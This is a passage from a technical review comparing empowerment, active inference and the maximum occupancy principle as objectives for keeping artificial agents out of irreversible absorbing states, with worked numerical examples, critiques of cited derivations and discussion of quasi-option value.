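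Curiosity may also favour an irreversible action. If an agent can only find out what is behind a door by going through it, and the door locks behind it, information gain counts in favour of going through. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* raises a different doubt, about whether curiosity helps an agent earn more reward. The paper measures regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. When the reward function is fixed, seeking information increases regret unless the information term is carefully scaled, and brings no advantage even then. The result reverses when an adversary picks the goal after seeing what data the agent has collected. Knowledge that isn't tied to one goal is then valuable, much as having options is valuable to an empowerment agent that does not yet know what it will want.

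### Flat preferences

An agent's preferences are flat if it prefers every state equally. Flat preferences can be used to test whether anything in active inference besides preferences protects options.

An active inference agent that prefers all states equally and has complete knowledge of a deterministic world is indifferent between being free and being trapped. It has no ambiguity to reduce and nothing to learn. With ten states, each has a preference probability of 0.1, so every step adds 2.30 nats to expected free energy wherever it leads. With a discount factor of 0.9, every course of action totals 23.0 nats, including entering an absorbing state immediately. By contrast, if the agent could move from each open state to any of the ten, one-step empowerment would be 3.32 bits outside the trap and zero inside.

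Even the slightest preference for the absorbing state is enough to make an agent enter it if the agent always minimizes expected free energy. If the preference for that state rises from 0.1 to 0.101 and the rest is shared equally among the other states, entering lowers the total expected free energy by about 0.11 nats relative to staying out. The agent will give up all its options for that difference. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw a harmless version of the same effect in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an early version of their paper. They gave an active inference agent in a four-room grid almost flat preferences, with a tiny excess for the cell that held food, and the agent went to that cell and stayed there.

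They also proved, more generally, that in a deterministic world with visible states and a discount factor, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising reward, where each state's reward is the logarithm of its preference. If the agent prefers all living states equally and gives death a much lower preference, it maximises survival. They ran an agent with preferences of this kind on the cart and pole, and it stayed away from large angles and behaved much like an agent with a reward of 1 for each step alive. In this setting, active inference adds no separate incentive to preserve options, and a designer could get the same behaviour from an ordinary reward function.

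When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with flat preferences is no longer indifferent, because it seeks varied outcomes. It may find that variety inside a trap, although seeking variety is often taken as a reason to expect the agent to stay free. Suppose four of the ten states form an absorbing region in which chance moves the agent to one of the four at each step, whatever it does. The entropy of this movement reduces the cost to 0.92 nats per step, or 9.2 in total, while moving freely among the six predictable states costs 23.0. The agent would therefore choose to enter the region, even though its empowerment there is zero.

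### Survival and exploration on the grid

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote apply these quantities in a grid with two unreliable food sources and a risk of starvation. Every agent starts out knowing that both sources are full. The active inference agent prefers all living states equally, so it has no direct preference for food. It seeks food because it would otherwise starve, and because it can only see whether a source has food by going there.

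That second motive is stronger than curiosity in the strict sense, because the experiment's formula uses ambiguity, which depends only on where the agent stands. Standing on a source lowers ambiguity by 0.69 nats at every step, even if the agent already knows what it will see. The limit on information gain therefore does not apply, and the agent always has a reason to stay on a source.

The agent does not always take the cheapest action. It picks each action with a probability that depends on its expected free energy and on a setting called precision, or inverse temperature. At a precision of 0.5, an action that is one nat cheaper than another is 1.6 times as likely. At a precision of 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Precision turned out to have a very large effect on how the agent lived:

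| Precision | Behaviour of the active inference agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Survived 539 steps on average; like all agents with a precision of 1 or less, it usually visited both sources and nearly every cell |
| 1.6 | Reached the second source in half of the episodes, typically only once |
| 2 | Spent 68% of its time on a single source |
| 2.5 | Reached the second source in 5% of episodes |
| 10 | Survived 4,883 steps on average; spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and visited a median of six cells |

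Survival rose steadily with precision, while exploration fell. The entropy of the agent's position dropped from 2.7 nats to 0.7, which is like going from an even spread over 15 cells to one over two cells. No level of precision gave the agent both the lifespan and the range of an agent that followed the maximum occupancy principle, the proposal that agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states.

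One version of the agent lived nine times as long as another, although all versions had the same preferences. A designer can set how bad death is by giving it a low preference, but an agent that does not reliably choose the actions it rates best will still die by mistake.

The empowerment agent also found a food source and stayed close to it. It looked only five steps ahead, so it could not take into account the other source, which was eight moves away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment and active inference behaved similarly. But the grid could hardly have shown a difference in how they treat absorbing states, because its only absorbing states are deaths, which score badly under both objectives. A sharper test would include an absorbing state that the active inference agent prefers to enter.

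### Three prices for death

The same experiment reveals how much depends on the terminal cost. At 13.8 nats for each step of being dead and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a terminal cost of 1,382 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried this value and two lower ones, and worked backwards from each to the preference it implies:

| Terminal cost | Implied preference for death | Behaviour |
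|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At precisions below about 2.5, the agent rates being nearly dead above being well fed |
| 100 | 0.37 | The agent avoids death, and its choices are more varied when it has plenty of energy |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | The agent lives much longer, in a much smaller part of the grid, and acts almost predictably when its energy is low |

The agent with a terminal cost of zero was in effect rewarded for starving, probably because staying alive kept adding ambiguity to its total cost, while dying stopped the total from growing. At high precision, the choice among the three terminal costs made almost no difference, because the agent settled on a food source under all of them.

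Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a value of 100 in their main experiments, including those that gave the survival figures above, although they knew that 1,382 was the value consistent with the agent's own preferences. They chose 100 because the agent then both survived and explored, whereas at 1,382 it lived long but did little. However, using 100 makes the penalties for death inconsistent. The penalty on the step in which the agent dies is 13.8 nats, which corresponds to a preference for death of one in a million, while the penalty for everything afterwards corresponds to a preference of 0.37. The total penalty for dying is about 113 nats, less than a tenth of the consistent figure.

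The lower terminal cost of 100 also works only because of how the preferences are scaled. The statement that a terminal cost of zero makes death as attractive as any other state implies that each living state also has a preference of 1, so the preferences are relative weights, not probabilities. If they had to add up to 1 over the 750 combinations of position and energy in which the agent is alive, each step of life would add about 6.6 nats of risk, for a total of about 660 over a long life. The agent would then do better to starve if the terminal cost were 100, but a terminal cost of 1,382 would still keep it alive. A terminal cost therefore has to be compared with the total risk the agent expects from staying alive.

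None of this refutes the claim that preferences can set the penalty for an irreversible outcome. The consistent penalty produced a very cautious agent, as the theory predicts. But the designers did not like this result and changed the penalty by hand, which they could not have done with empowerment. The behaviour they report for softer penalties therefore reflects their judgement about how much caution is enough.

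### Holes and Frisbees

Sajid and colleagues' frozen lake does contain an absorbing state worth entering, and they varied the agent's preferences. The Frisbee and the hole were each three moves from the start. The agent knew which two cells they occupied but did not know at first which one held the Frisbee. Episodes lasted at most 15 steps.

With preferences for the Frisbee and against the hole, the agent learned the right route within ten episodes. Sajid and colleagues then swapped the two cells several times during a run of 500 episodes. After each swap, the agent fell in the hole, inferred that the cells had changed places and took the right route in the next episode. It still averaged 98.9 out of 100, compared with about 65 for the three reinforcement learning agents. It did well partly because its built-in model included the possibility of a swap. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reinforcement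 learning agent with a richer design might have done as well.

An agent without preferences ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee, and averaged 50. Reaching either one reveals where the other is, so the two cells were equally informative. As with the locked door, the agent entered absorbing states out of curiosity, not at random. Once it had learned the layout, it had no further reason to go anywhere in particular.

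Sajid and colleagues also tried an agent that disliked the hole but had no preference for the Frisbee. It avoided both cells and wandered until time ran out in every episode, scoring zero. Curiosity did not help because the expected penalty for entering a cell was larger than the information gained. The hole carried a penalty of 1.61 nats, so entering one of the two cells would have carried an average penalty of 0.80 nats in the first step alone, while the agent would have gained at most 0.69 nats by learning which cell was which. An agent that preferred the Frisbee but had no preference about the hole worked almost perfectly, with an average score of 99.5. An agent given only dangers to avoid may therefore never commit to anything, including the outcome it was built to reach.

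In the last set of experiments, the agents learned their preferences by counting what they observed and coming to expect more of it. Some fell in the hole early on and could not leave, so they kept observing it for the rest of the episode. The count grew, and they came to seek the hole. Others found the Frisbee first and came to seek that instead. When an agent had to learn both its preferences and the layout of the lake, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

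Sajid and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because in their view an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent pattern of behavior, whatever an observer thinks of it. For a designer worried about irreversible outcomes, it is the most troubling result in the paper, because the agent came to prefer the hole as a result of being unable to leave it. An absorbing state produces the same observation over and over, so an agent that learns to prefer what it often observes will learn to prefer staying there.

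Natural selection protects animals from the worst of this, since an animal that dies in a hole cannot learn to prefer it. The simulated agents, however, started a new episode after every fall. Many real machines also get another chance. When a robot gets stuck in a corner, someone retrieves it, recharges it and sends it out again with its memory of the corner intact.

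## The case that the two objectives are one

Empowerment agents and active inference agents can differ in whether they choose to enter an absorbing state. But some proponents of active inference hold that it includes empowerment as a special case. If so, the difference comes entirely from preferences, and an active inference agent with no strong preferences should protect its options as an empowerment agent does.

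In an appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) derive an equation in which free energy is risk minus empowerment. They conclude that empowerment is active inference "when we can ignore risk", meaning when all policies are equally risky. The algebra works under a condition they state, but what they call empowerment is not the quantity that keeps an agent out of absorbing states.

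### Risk minus empowerment

The equation concerns generalised free energy, which scores the probabilities that an agent gives to all its policies. A policy, π, is a sequence of actions here. Generalised free energy is the average expected free energy of the policies minus the entropy of the agent's choice among them. Since expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity, there are three terms:

F = average risk + w × ambiguity − H(π)

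The weight w is normally 1. Friston and colleagues let it vary, and set it so that the weighted ambiguity equals H(π given s). This is how uncertain an onlooker would still be about the agent's policy after learning the state, s, in which the agent ended up. The last two terms then combine, because H(π) − H(π given s) is the mutual information between policy and end state:

F = average of D[Q(s given π) ‖ P(s)] − I(π; s)

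The divergence is the risk of a policy, and Friston and colleagues label the term I(π; s) empowerment. If every policy has the same risk, the agent can lower F only by raising I(π; s). The maximum of I(π; s) over all ways of choosing among policies is the empowerment of the agent's current state. The lowest possible F is therefore the common risk minus that empowerment.

The choice of weight matters, but no weight can make the equation hold when the agent can see its state and several policies lead to the same place. Ambiguity is then zero, while H(π given s) is positive. Suppose a robot's motors have burnt out but it can still issue five different commands. With the usual weight of 1, the entropy term lowers the robot's free energy by up to ln 5, or 1.61 nats, when it varies its commands, even though they have no effect and the mutual information is zero.

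Even with the right weight, the equation does not reward influence itself. Average risk already includes I(π; s), because policies that lead to different places can't all match the same preferences. Subtracting I(π; s) cancels that part and leaves F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)], which depends only on the overall mix of end states. Suppose two agents each prefer two rooms equally. One chooses a room by tossing a coin, so its policy determines where it ends up. The other has a single policy that puts it in one of the rooms at random. Risk and information are both 0.69 nats for the first agent and both zero for the second, so F is zero in each case.

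Friston and colleagues note that risk equals this mutual information once the end states match the preferences. In another result in their appendix, for a weight of 1, the quantity to be minimized even includes mutual information between policies and outcomes. They conclude that policies and outcomes become independent when free energy reaches its lower bound. An agent at that bound would have no effective empowerment over its outcomes.

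### Two dead ends

The more serious problem for absorbing states is that I(π; s) measures the choice an agent is making now, not the choices it will have afterwards. For example, an agent might face two paths, each leading through a locking door into a cell where its actions have no effect. If it chooses evenly between the paths, I(π; s) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because its choice determines which cell it ends up in. Both cells have zero empowerment. If the agent prefers the two cells equally, its free energy is also zero, the lowest possible value.

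Suppose the agent can also stay at the fork, and prefers the fork and the two cells equally. All three options are then equally risky, so this is the case in which empowerment and active inference are supposed to coincide. I(π; s) is highest, at 1.10 nats, when the agent chooses each option a third of the time. An agent that maximizes it therefore locks itself in a cell two times out of three. If it faces the same choice at every step, its chance of still being at the fork after ten steps is one in 59,049. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because there are still only three possible end states and I(π; s) is still highest when they are equally likely.

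An agent that moves to the state with the most empowerment would stay at the fork forever, since one-step empowerment is 1.10 nats there and zero in the cells. The entropy in Friston and colleagues' equation is over the routes open to the agent now, and taking one can use up all of them. The equation therefore recovers effective empowerment, although they describe their term as a reason to avoid situations with only one "escape route". The case for empowerment as a safeguard relies instead on the potential empowerment of the states the agent will reach.

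Active inference allows a designer to add the missing protection by giving states with more empowerment a much higher preference. But the protection would then come from the designer's choice of preferences rather than from the equation.

### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer argues more generally that both objectives are ways of maximising entropy under constraints. An empowerment agent seeks varied actions, but only to the extent that they reliably affect what it observes. An active inference agent keeps its predicted states as varied as its preferences and its need for clear observations allow.

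To connect the two, Kiefer rewrites empowerment in the form of a free energy. The derivation starts from this line:

I(π; o) = H(π) − H(o given π)

Kiefer's formula for mutual information is wrong. Mutual information is either H(π) − H(π given o) or H(o) − H(o given π), but the formula takes H(π) from the first and H(o given π) from the second. In an absorbing state with two equally likely policies, it gives 0.69 nats when the true value is zero. For an agent with a single policy whose outcome is a coin toss, it gives −0.69, which is impossible for mutual information. The same line correctly equates I(π; o) with a divergence, so its two sides are inconsistent. Kiefer states the right formulas earlier in the paper, but the error appears in both the preprint and the published version.

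Kiefer concludes that maximising empowerment means minimising ambiguity minus the information that policies carry about the end state. The derivation also leaves out any uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. With these errors corrected, the result is

I(π; o) = I(π; s) − I(π; s given o)

An agent's influence over what it observes equals its influence over the state, minus the part its observations don't reveal. Kiefer is therefore right that empowerment gives an agent reasons to seek both control and informative observations. But empowerment subtracts only this unrevealed influence, not ambiguity. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and a screen correctly shows its position next to a random digit. Empowerment is 0.69 nats, because the digit doesn't hide the position. Ambiguity is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so Kiefer's formula would put empowerment at −1.61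 nats.

Kiefer also has a simpler argument. Without preferences, expected free energy reduces to minus the information gain, so minimising it maximises the mutual information between hidden states and observations. But this quantity measures information about the world, not influence over it. An agent that looks at a die someone else has rolled gains 1.79 nats, but its empowerment over the die is zero.

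Kiefer also accepts that adding preferences to empowerment should change behaviour significantly, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open. The two objectives can therefore favour opposite actions when an absorbing state is reachable, even if both are forms of constrained entropy maximisation, because the best action depends on the constraint.

### Weaker kinds of unity

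The two objectives might be separate and still lead to similar behaviour. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) argues that empowerment rises as a by-product of minimising free energy, so designers don't need to add it as a goal. The argument uses subjective empowerment, which the agent calculates from its own beliefs. As an agent explores, its beliefs become more accurate and it can better predict what its actions will do. The paper reports that subjective empowerment increased as an agent explored.

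The two objectives plausibly coincide when exploration is safe, since a lost agent gains empowerment by finding out where it is. But the FrozenLake agent without preferences explored until it fell into the hole, where it knew the full layout but could no longer act on that knowledge. The 2026 paper itself notes that once an agent pursues an objective, the range of actions it will take shrinks, and so does its empowerment.

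*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) unifies the method rather than the objectives. In its framework, an agent first works out what it believes would follow from each sequence of actions. An intrinsic motivation is a rule for scoring the sequences using only those beliefs. Agents with different motivations can form beliefs in the same way but still score the sequences by different rules.

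### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a third objective as an alternative to both. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as many different paths through actions and states as it can over its future. It values food and safety only because they let it keep moving. The value of a state is

V(s) = average of the sum over t of γᵗ × [α H(A given sₜ) + β H(S′ given sₜ, aₜ)]

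Here γ is the discount factor. H(A given sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′ given sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has acted. The action weight, α, must be positive, while the state weight, β, can be zero or more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that varies smoothly with probability, assigns higher values to rarer steps and adds up along a path.

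In their models, an agent in an absorbing state has only one action, "stay", which always has the same result. Both entropies are therefore zero at every step, and so is the value of the state. As with empowerment, no state can score lower, and the designer doesn't have to specify how bad death is.

The agent does not always avoid absorbing states, though, because it has to vary its actions to score anything. With an action weight of 1 and a state weight of zero, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the discounted value of what follows. At the fork with two dead ends, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a 4% chance of entering one of them at each step, so it remains free for only about 26 steps on average. If it had two safe actions at the fork instead of only staying put, the chance of locking itself in would fall below one in 10²⁹ per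 step. The maximum occupancy principle therefore protects an agent well only if the agent can vary its actions while staying free.

### Dancing poles and four rooms

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, tested all three objectives on a grid and a cart-pole task. The agents could see everything relevant. The empowerment agent favoured unstable balance points, and it and the active inference agent both kept to a small set of states and actions. The maximum occupancy agent explored the grid and swung the pole as if dancing.

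Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues later described the agents more fully, using a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. An agent used one unit of energy per step. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. The active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead but still used only part of the grid. The maximum occupancy agent built up a reserve of energy and travelled through all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went straight to food.

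On the cart and pole, an agent entered an absorbing state if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The maximum occupancy agent used much of the permitted range, while the other two avoided large angles. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot without any reward. Its only absorbing states were falling over and raising its body too high. It learned to steady itself and walk around, sometimes jumping or spinning. When they added hunger and a distant food source, the robot went directly to the food, then made random excursions from there.

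These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to survive without any preferences, as long as absorbing states have zero value. They are weaker evidence that the maximum occupancy principle is the best of the three objectives, because the main measure of success was varied behaviour, which this principle maximises. Kiefer adds that the ambiguity term in active inference has no effect when agents can see everything. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote answered this objection in a 2026 food-source simulation by hiding the state of the food, and the maximum occupancy agent again travelled more widely than the others.

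Researchers also disagree about whether active inference rules out varied behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected free energy is deterministic, except when there are ties. Kiefer replies that generalised free energy includes the entropy of the agent's choice of policy, so an agent minimising it would vary its actions. Each is right about the formula they use. But an objective can reward varied choices even when those choices make no difference, as with the robot that has five useless commands.

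### Is death a low-entropy state?

Kiefer's main objection to the maximum occupancy principle is that real death is unlike the absorbing states in the principle's models. A dead organism's remains can take so many arrangements that death has much higher entropy than life, so an agent that maximises entropy should, other things being equal, find death attractive. Kiefer infers that the principle works only because its models separate the agent's actions from the rest of the world in advance, which builds in a kind of survival constraint. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept a version of this. They say the constraint that keeps an agent alive is explicit in active inference and implicit in how their own models treat terminal states.

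Whether the objection succeeds depends on the weights. With a state weight of zero, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used in most of their experiments, only the entropy of the agent's actions counts. A dead organism takes no actions, so it scores zero however its matter disperses.

With a positive state weight, the objection can be decisive. Suppose a living agent chooses evenly among five actions, which is worth 1.61 nats per step at an action weight of 1. After death it has no actions, but its next state is more random. With a state weight of 0.3, death scores higher per step if it spreads the next state evenly over more than 214 times as many possibilities as life does. With a state weight of 1, more than five times as many is enough. Life and death must be compared at the same level of detail, because a living body is also full of random molecular motion. A model that counted molecules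 only after death would score death too high relative to life.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed a mild form of this attraction. They made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped at random whatever it did. Agents with a larger state weight spent more time there, while agents with a higher discount factor spent less, because an agent in the noise could not reliably get food and would eventually starve. On a track with one noisy half, agents with a positive state weight preferred the noisy side, even though this shortened their lives considerably in some cases. Looking further ahead protected agents from the noisy room only because starvation had zero value. If death produced entropy at every step, looking further ahead would make death more attractive.

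The state weight can also have milder effects. In another simulation, an agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. It left the fence open about half the time with a state weight of zero, but nearly always when the state and action weights were equal. In both simulations, the agent sought randomness that it did not produce itself.

A state weight of zero still leaves a difficulty, because the value of an absorbing state then depends on which actions the designer lists as available there. The robot with burnt-out motors can still issue five commands. If the designer lists these as actions, the robot can collect 1.61 nats per step forever by choosing among them at random, as much as a working robot with five actions. It scores zero only if the designer removes them from the list.

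Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative state weight would approximate empowerment because it penalises unpredictable results. But for a single step, with weights of 1 and −1, their formula becomes H(A) − H(S′ given A), which has the same form as Kiefer's mistaken expression for mutual information and also gives the broken robot 1.61 nats.

Empowerment avoids both problems. The scattering of a dead agent's matter, like the flickering of the lamp in front of the broken robot's camera, doesn't depend on what the agent does, so empowerment is zero however random the scattering is and however many useless commands remain. In the published version of the paper, Kiefer adds that death may be lower in "agent-caused entropy" even if it is higher in entropy overall. Mutual information measures the entropy that an agent's actions account for, so this qualification brings the maximum occupancy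 principle closer to empowerment.

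## Does planning over future beliefs keep options open?

Planning over future beliefs leads an active inference agent to delay irreversible steps while it has something useful to learn, even if its objective does not protect its options. An agent that expects to learn something useful soon has a reason to put off any step it can't take back. Sophisticated inference (Friston et al., 2020) lets the agent take this into account because it plans over what the agent will believe later as well as what will happen. Once nothing useful is left to learn, the agent takes the step and puts no value on the options it loses.

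### Beliefs about later beliefs

A standard active inference agent compares fixed sequences of actions. Friston and colleagues call their planner "sophisticated", a term from economics for someone who has beliefs about beliefs. For each action it could take next, the planner calculates the risk and ambiguity of that one step. It then works out the beliefs it would hold after each observation the action might produce. It repeats this process from each of those sets of beliefs until it reaches its planning horizon.

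To score the first action, the planner works back from the end:

G(action now) = risk + ambiguity of the next step + average G of the actions that follow

The average covers what the agent will observe and what it will then do, neither of which it knows yet. It weights each observation by its predicted probability, and each later action by the probability that the agent would choose it after that observation. Actions with a lower G are more likely to be chosen. Because the later action can depend on the observation, the plan contains rules such as "if the cue points left, go left".

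With four actions and two possible observations, each further step multiplies the number of branches in the tree of possibilities by eight, which gives more than a billion after ten steps. Friston and colleagues' planner therefore stops following a branch when the probability of the observation, or of the agent choosing the action, falls below 1/16.

### A maze with arms that lock

The following original example adapts a maze that Friston and colleagues simulated. An agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. At each move it can go to the centre, the left arm, the right arm or a cue, but once it enters an arm it can never leave. For each move the agent spends in the good arm, it has a 90% chance of a reward and a 10% chance of a punishment. The odds are reversed in the other arm. The agent begins with no idea which arm is good, but the cue always points to the good one.

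A reward has a cost of −2 nats, a punishment +2, and everything else zero. (These costs leave out a constant that is the same for every plan of a given length, which is why expected free energy can be negative here.) Over two moves, the main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter an arm at once | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
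| Read the cue, then wait | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Read the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | −1.6 | 0.69 | −2.29 |

An agent that enters an arm without reading the cue is as likely to meet punishment as reward, so its expected cost is zero. It learns something from the two payoffs, but less than it would have learned from the cue. An agent that has read the cue expects a cost of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2, or −1.6, from its second move.

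The planner therefore delays the irreversible step by one move and then takes it. Reading the cue scores slightly worse under Friston and colleagues' averaging than in the table, because the average includes the chance that the agent will choose badly afterwards. Its score is −1.76, still much better than −0.51 for entering an arm or −0.42 for staying (lower is better).

An agent that seeks empowerment never enters either arm, because its empowerment there is zero. At the centre or the cue, it can reach four locations in one move, so its empowerment is 2 bits. It also has no particular reason to read the cue.

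A designer might try to combine the two objectives by subtracting a bonus for the empowerment the agent has left at the end. Waiting outside keeps 2 bits of empowerment, or 1.39 nats, while entering the indicated arm is better by 1.6 nats without the bonus. The agent therefore still enters the arm unless the bonus's weight exceeds 1.6 / 1.39, or about 1.15, above which it stays out however sure it is of the reward. If the maze lasts three moves, this critical weight doubles to 2.31, since the agent now receives the good arm's reward twice. If the agent receives the bonus at every move, the critical weight stays at 1.15 for a maze of any length.

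Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues measured empowerment in a similar maze in their 2026 paper *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, which presents empowerment as a by-product of minimising free energy. They counted distinguishable observations instead of locations. At the start, both arms offer the same even chance of cheese or a shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, the cue or an arm, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it reads the cue, its three actions have three different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. But an agent that likes cheese always enters an arm next, where its empowerment is zero, a sequence the paper describes as "the Cue and then the trap".

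### The value of waiting

In the worked example, a fixed plan such as "read the cue, then go left" scores only −0.69, because left is the wrong arm half the time. The agent gains 1.6 nats over this plan by choosing its arm after reading the cue, which it can do only if it is still outside both arms at that point.

Economists call this quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in 1974, and Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) recall in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original setting was an irreversible decision to develop land when information about the consequences might still arrive. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost–benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It lists three conditions: irreversibility, uncertainty and a chance to learn.

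Removing each condition from the maze in turn has a different effect:

- Without the cue, an agent that waits learns nothing, so waiting is worth nothing.
- Without uncertainty, the agent already knows the good arm and loses 1.6 nats for each move it waits.
- Without irreversibility, the agent can try an arm and switch if the payoff is bad. That plan scores −1.79, so the advantage of reading the cue first falls from 1.78 nats to 0.50.

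Waiting also uses up a move that the agent could have spent in the good arm. Suppose the agent is already 70% sure that the good arm is on the left. Leaving curiosity aside, the left arm is then worth 0.64 nats per move, or 1.28 over two moves, while reading the cue first is worth 1.6. Learning improves the second move by 0.96 nats, but the agent gives up 0.64 on the first, so waiting is better by only 0.32.

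Economists have names for both figures, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has waited, which is 0.96 here. The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for investments is the net value of waiting, given that one will learn, which is 0.32. The agent should base its decision on the net value. In this maze, that value falls to zero once the agent is 75% sure of the good arm. With ten moves instead of two, the agent would have to be 95% sure before entering at once, because a mistake would last longer.

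### Limits of the economic result

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that the prospect of learning should make a decision-maker more reluctant to commit. Their proofs cover all-or-nothing choices, like the arms of the maze, and benefits proportional to the amount of development. *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any level of development between none and full. Economists have since disagreed about how often the effect fails in such cases. It can fail because someone who expects to know more later may be able to make up for a modest early commitment, which makes that commitment less risky. A robot deciding how much of a limited material to use faces this kind of choice.

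Waiting can also require an irreversible commitment. The OECD points out that money spent on a policy may be as impossible to recover as the benefits the policy protects. Its example is a fishing fleet, whose boats have few other uses. An agent may likewise have to use up fuel to stay out of an absorbing state. When both options are irreversible, the prospect of learning doesn't automatically favour caution.

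A planner also counts only the learning that its model predicts. Suppose the agent in the maze has read the cue and has ten moves left, but there is a 30% chance that the good and bad arms will swap after the next move. If the model includes the swap, and the agent will see whether it has happened, entering now is worth about 7.4 nats and waiting one move is worth 14.4. If the model omits the swap, the agent enters immediately. An agent maximizing empowerment would stay outside in both cases, even if nobody had anticipated the swap, but it would also stay outside after the danger had passed.

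### When there is nothing left to learn

After reading the cue, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment and knows the maze completely. Sophisticated inference gives no weight to those 2 bits. The agent waited only because the cue would help it choose a better option, not because it valued keeping its options open.

Some researchers see a more general preference for open options in the entropy term of expected free energy. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that when preferences for reward are strong enough, the agent picks a plan with the highest expected reward and breaks ties by choosing one with the highest entropy of future states. They describe this as keeping options open and cite Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's work on empowerment. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational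 Inference*, similarly read the term as "keeping future states open for adaptation".

This is a very weak safeguard. It only breaks ties, so any difference in reward overrides it. In a deterministic world it can't even break a tie between an open room and a locked one, as with the flat preferences described earlier.

### Simulated rats

Friston and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated rat in a T-maze with the same costs of −2 and +2 and a cue that was right 95% of the time. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each and started every trial at the centre. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left, so the rat could eventually stop consulting the cue.

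A rat that planned two moves ahead consulted the cue until trial 16, when it began going directly to the left arm. A rat that planned only one move ahead made this switch at trial 10, although it had been less confident about its early moves. The reward was always on the left, so the rat that planned one move ahead did slightly better.

The worked example suggests why the rat with the longer horizon took longer to switch. In it, a planner that looks one move ahead stops reading the cue once it is about 60% sure which arm is good. A planner that looks two moves ahead, and assumes it will choose its second move well, needs to be about 77% sure before it stops. It counts the cue's benefit to the next move, and it also accounts for a wrong choice lasting both moves.

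Looking ahead became an advantage when Friston and colleagues made the cue mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1 nat. The two-move planner still consulted the cue and switched at trial 12. The one-move planner stayed at the centre throughout, so it avoided every punishment but learned nothing and collected no rewards.

In the worked example, the same shortsightedness instead leads an agent to commit without reading the cue. A one-move planner would score an unpleasant cue at 0.31 and an arm at −0.37, so it would enter an arm at random. An agent that compared fixed two-move sequences would make the same mistake. It would give up at most 0.18 nats to read the cue, while the sophisticated planner would give up as much as 1.78.

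Friston and colleagues also put a rat in an eight-by-eight maze where some squares gave mild shocks. The rat knew which squares these were and preferred to be near the centre. When it planned fewer than four moves ahead, it got stuck close to its target, behind a barrier of unpleasant squares. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path and arrived in eight moves, sometimes moving away from the centre. Nothing in this maze was irreversible, but the shortsighted rat stayed put as if in an absorbing state, because every way out looked worse.

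When Friston and colleagues removed the rat's knowledge of the shocks and its preference for the centre, curiosity led it to visit nearly every square in 64 moves. A rat without curiosity went back to its starting square after one move and stayed there.

These simulations are good evidence that planning over beliefs makes an agent willing to use moves to gather information before it commits. They provide much less evidence about how it handles permanent loss, because a rat in the wrong arm lost at most one further move before the next trial returned it to the centre.

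### Optimal for reward

Da Costa and colleagues also worked out when active inference finds the best plan. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a policy by choosing the best last move for every possible state, then the best second-to-last move given those choices, and so on back to the present.

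Standard active inference is provably Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. Sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. Standard active inference can fail at longer horizons because it evaluates an action by combining the scores of all the action sequences that begin with it, including many that the agent would later abandon. Sophisticated inference counts only the actions that would look best in each later situation.

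The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world, that its beliefs are exactly right given its observations, and that its preferences are so strong that only the highest reward matters. Da Costa and colleagues note that Friston and colleagues' planner does not generally meet the second condition, because it uses approximations to save computation.

The third condition shows why the agent waits before choosing. If a designer multiplies all the costs in the maze by 100, reading the cue first is worth 160 nats, while curiosity about it is still worth only 0.69, so the agent would read the cue even without curiosity. An ordinary reward maximiser that kept track of its beliefs would do the same, and Friston and colleagues say that in this limit their method matches a form of reinforcement learning that plans over beliefs.

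Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, explain the result in more general terms. They show that an agent can plan recursively when three things fit together:

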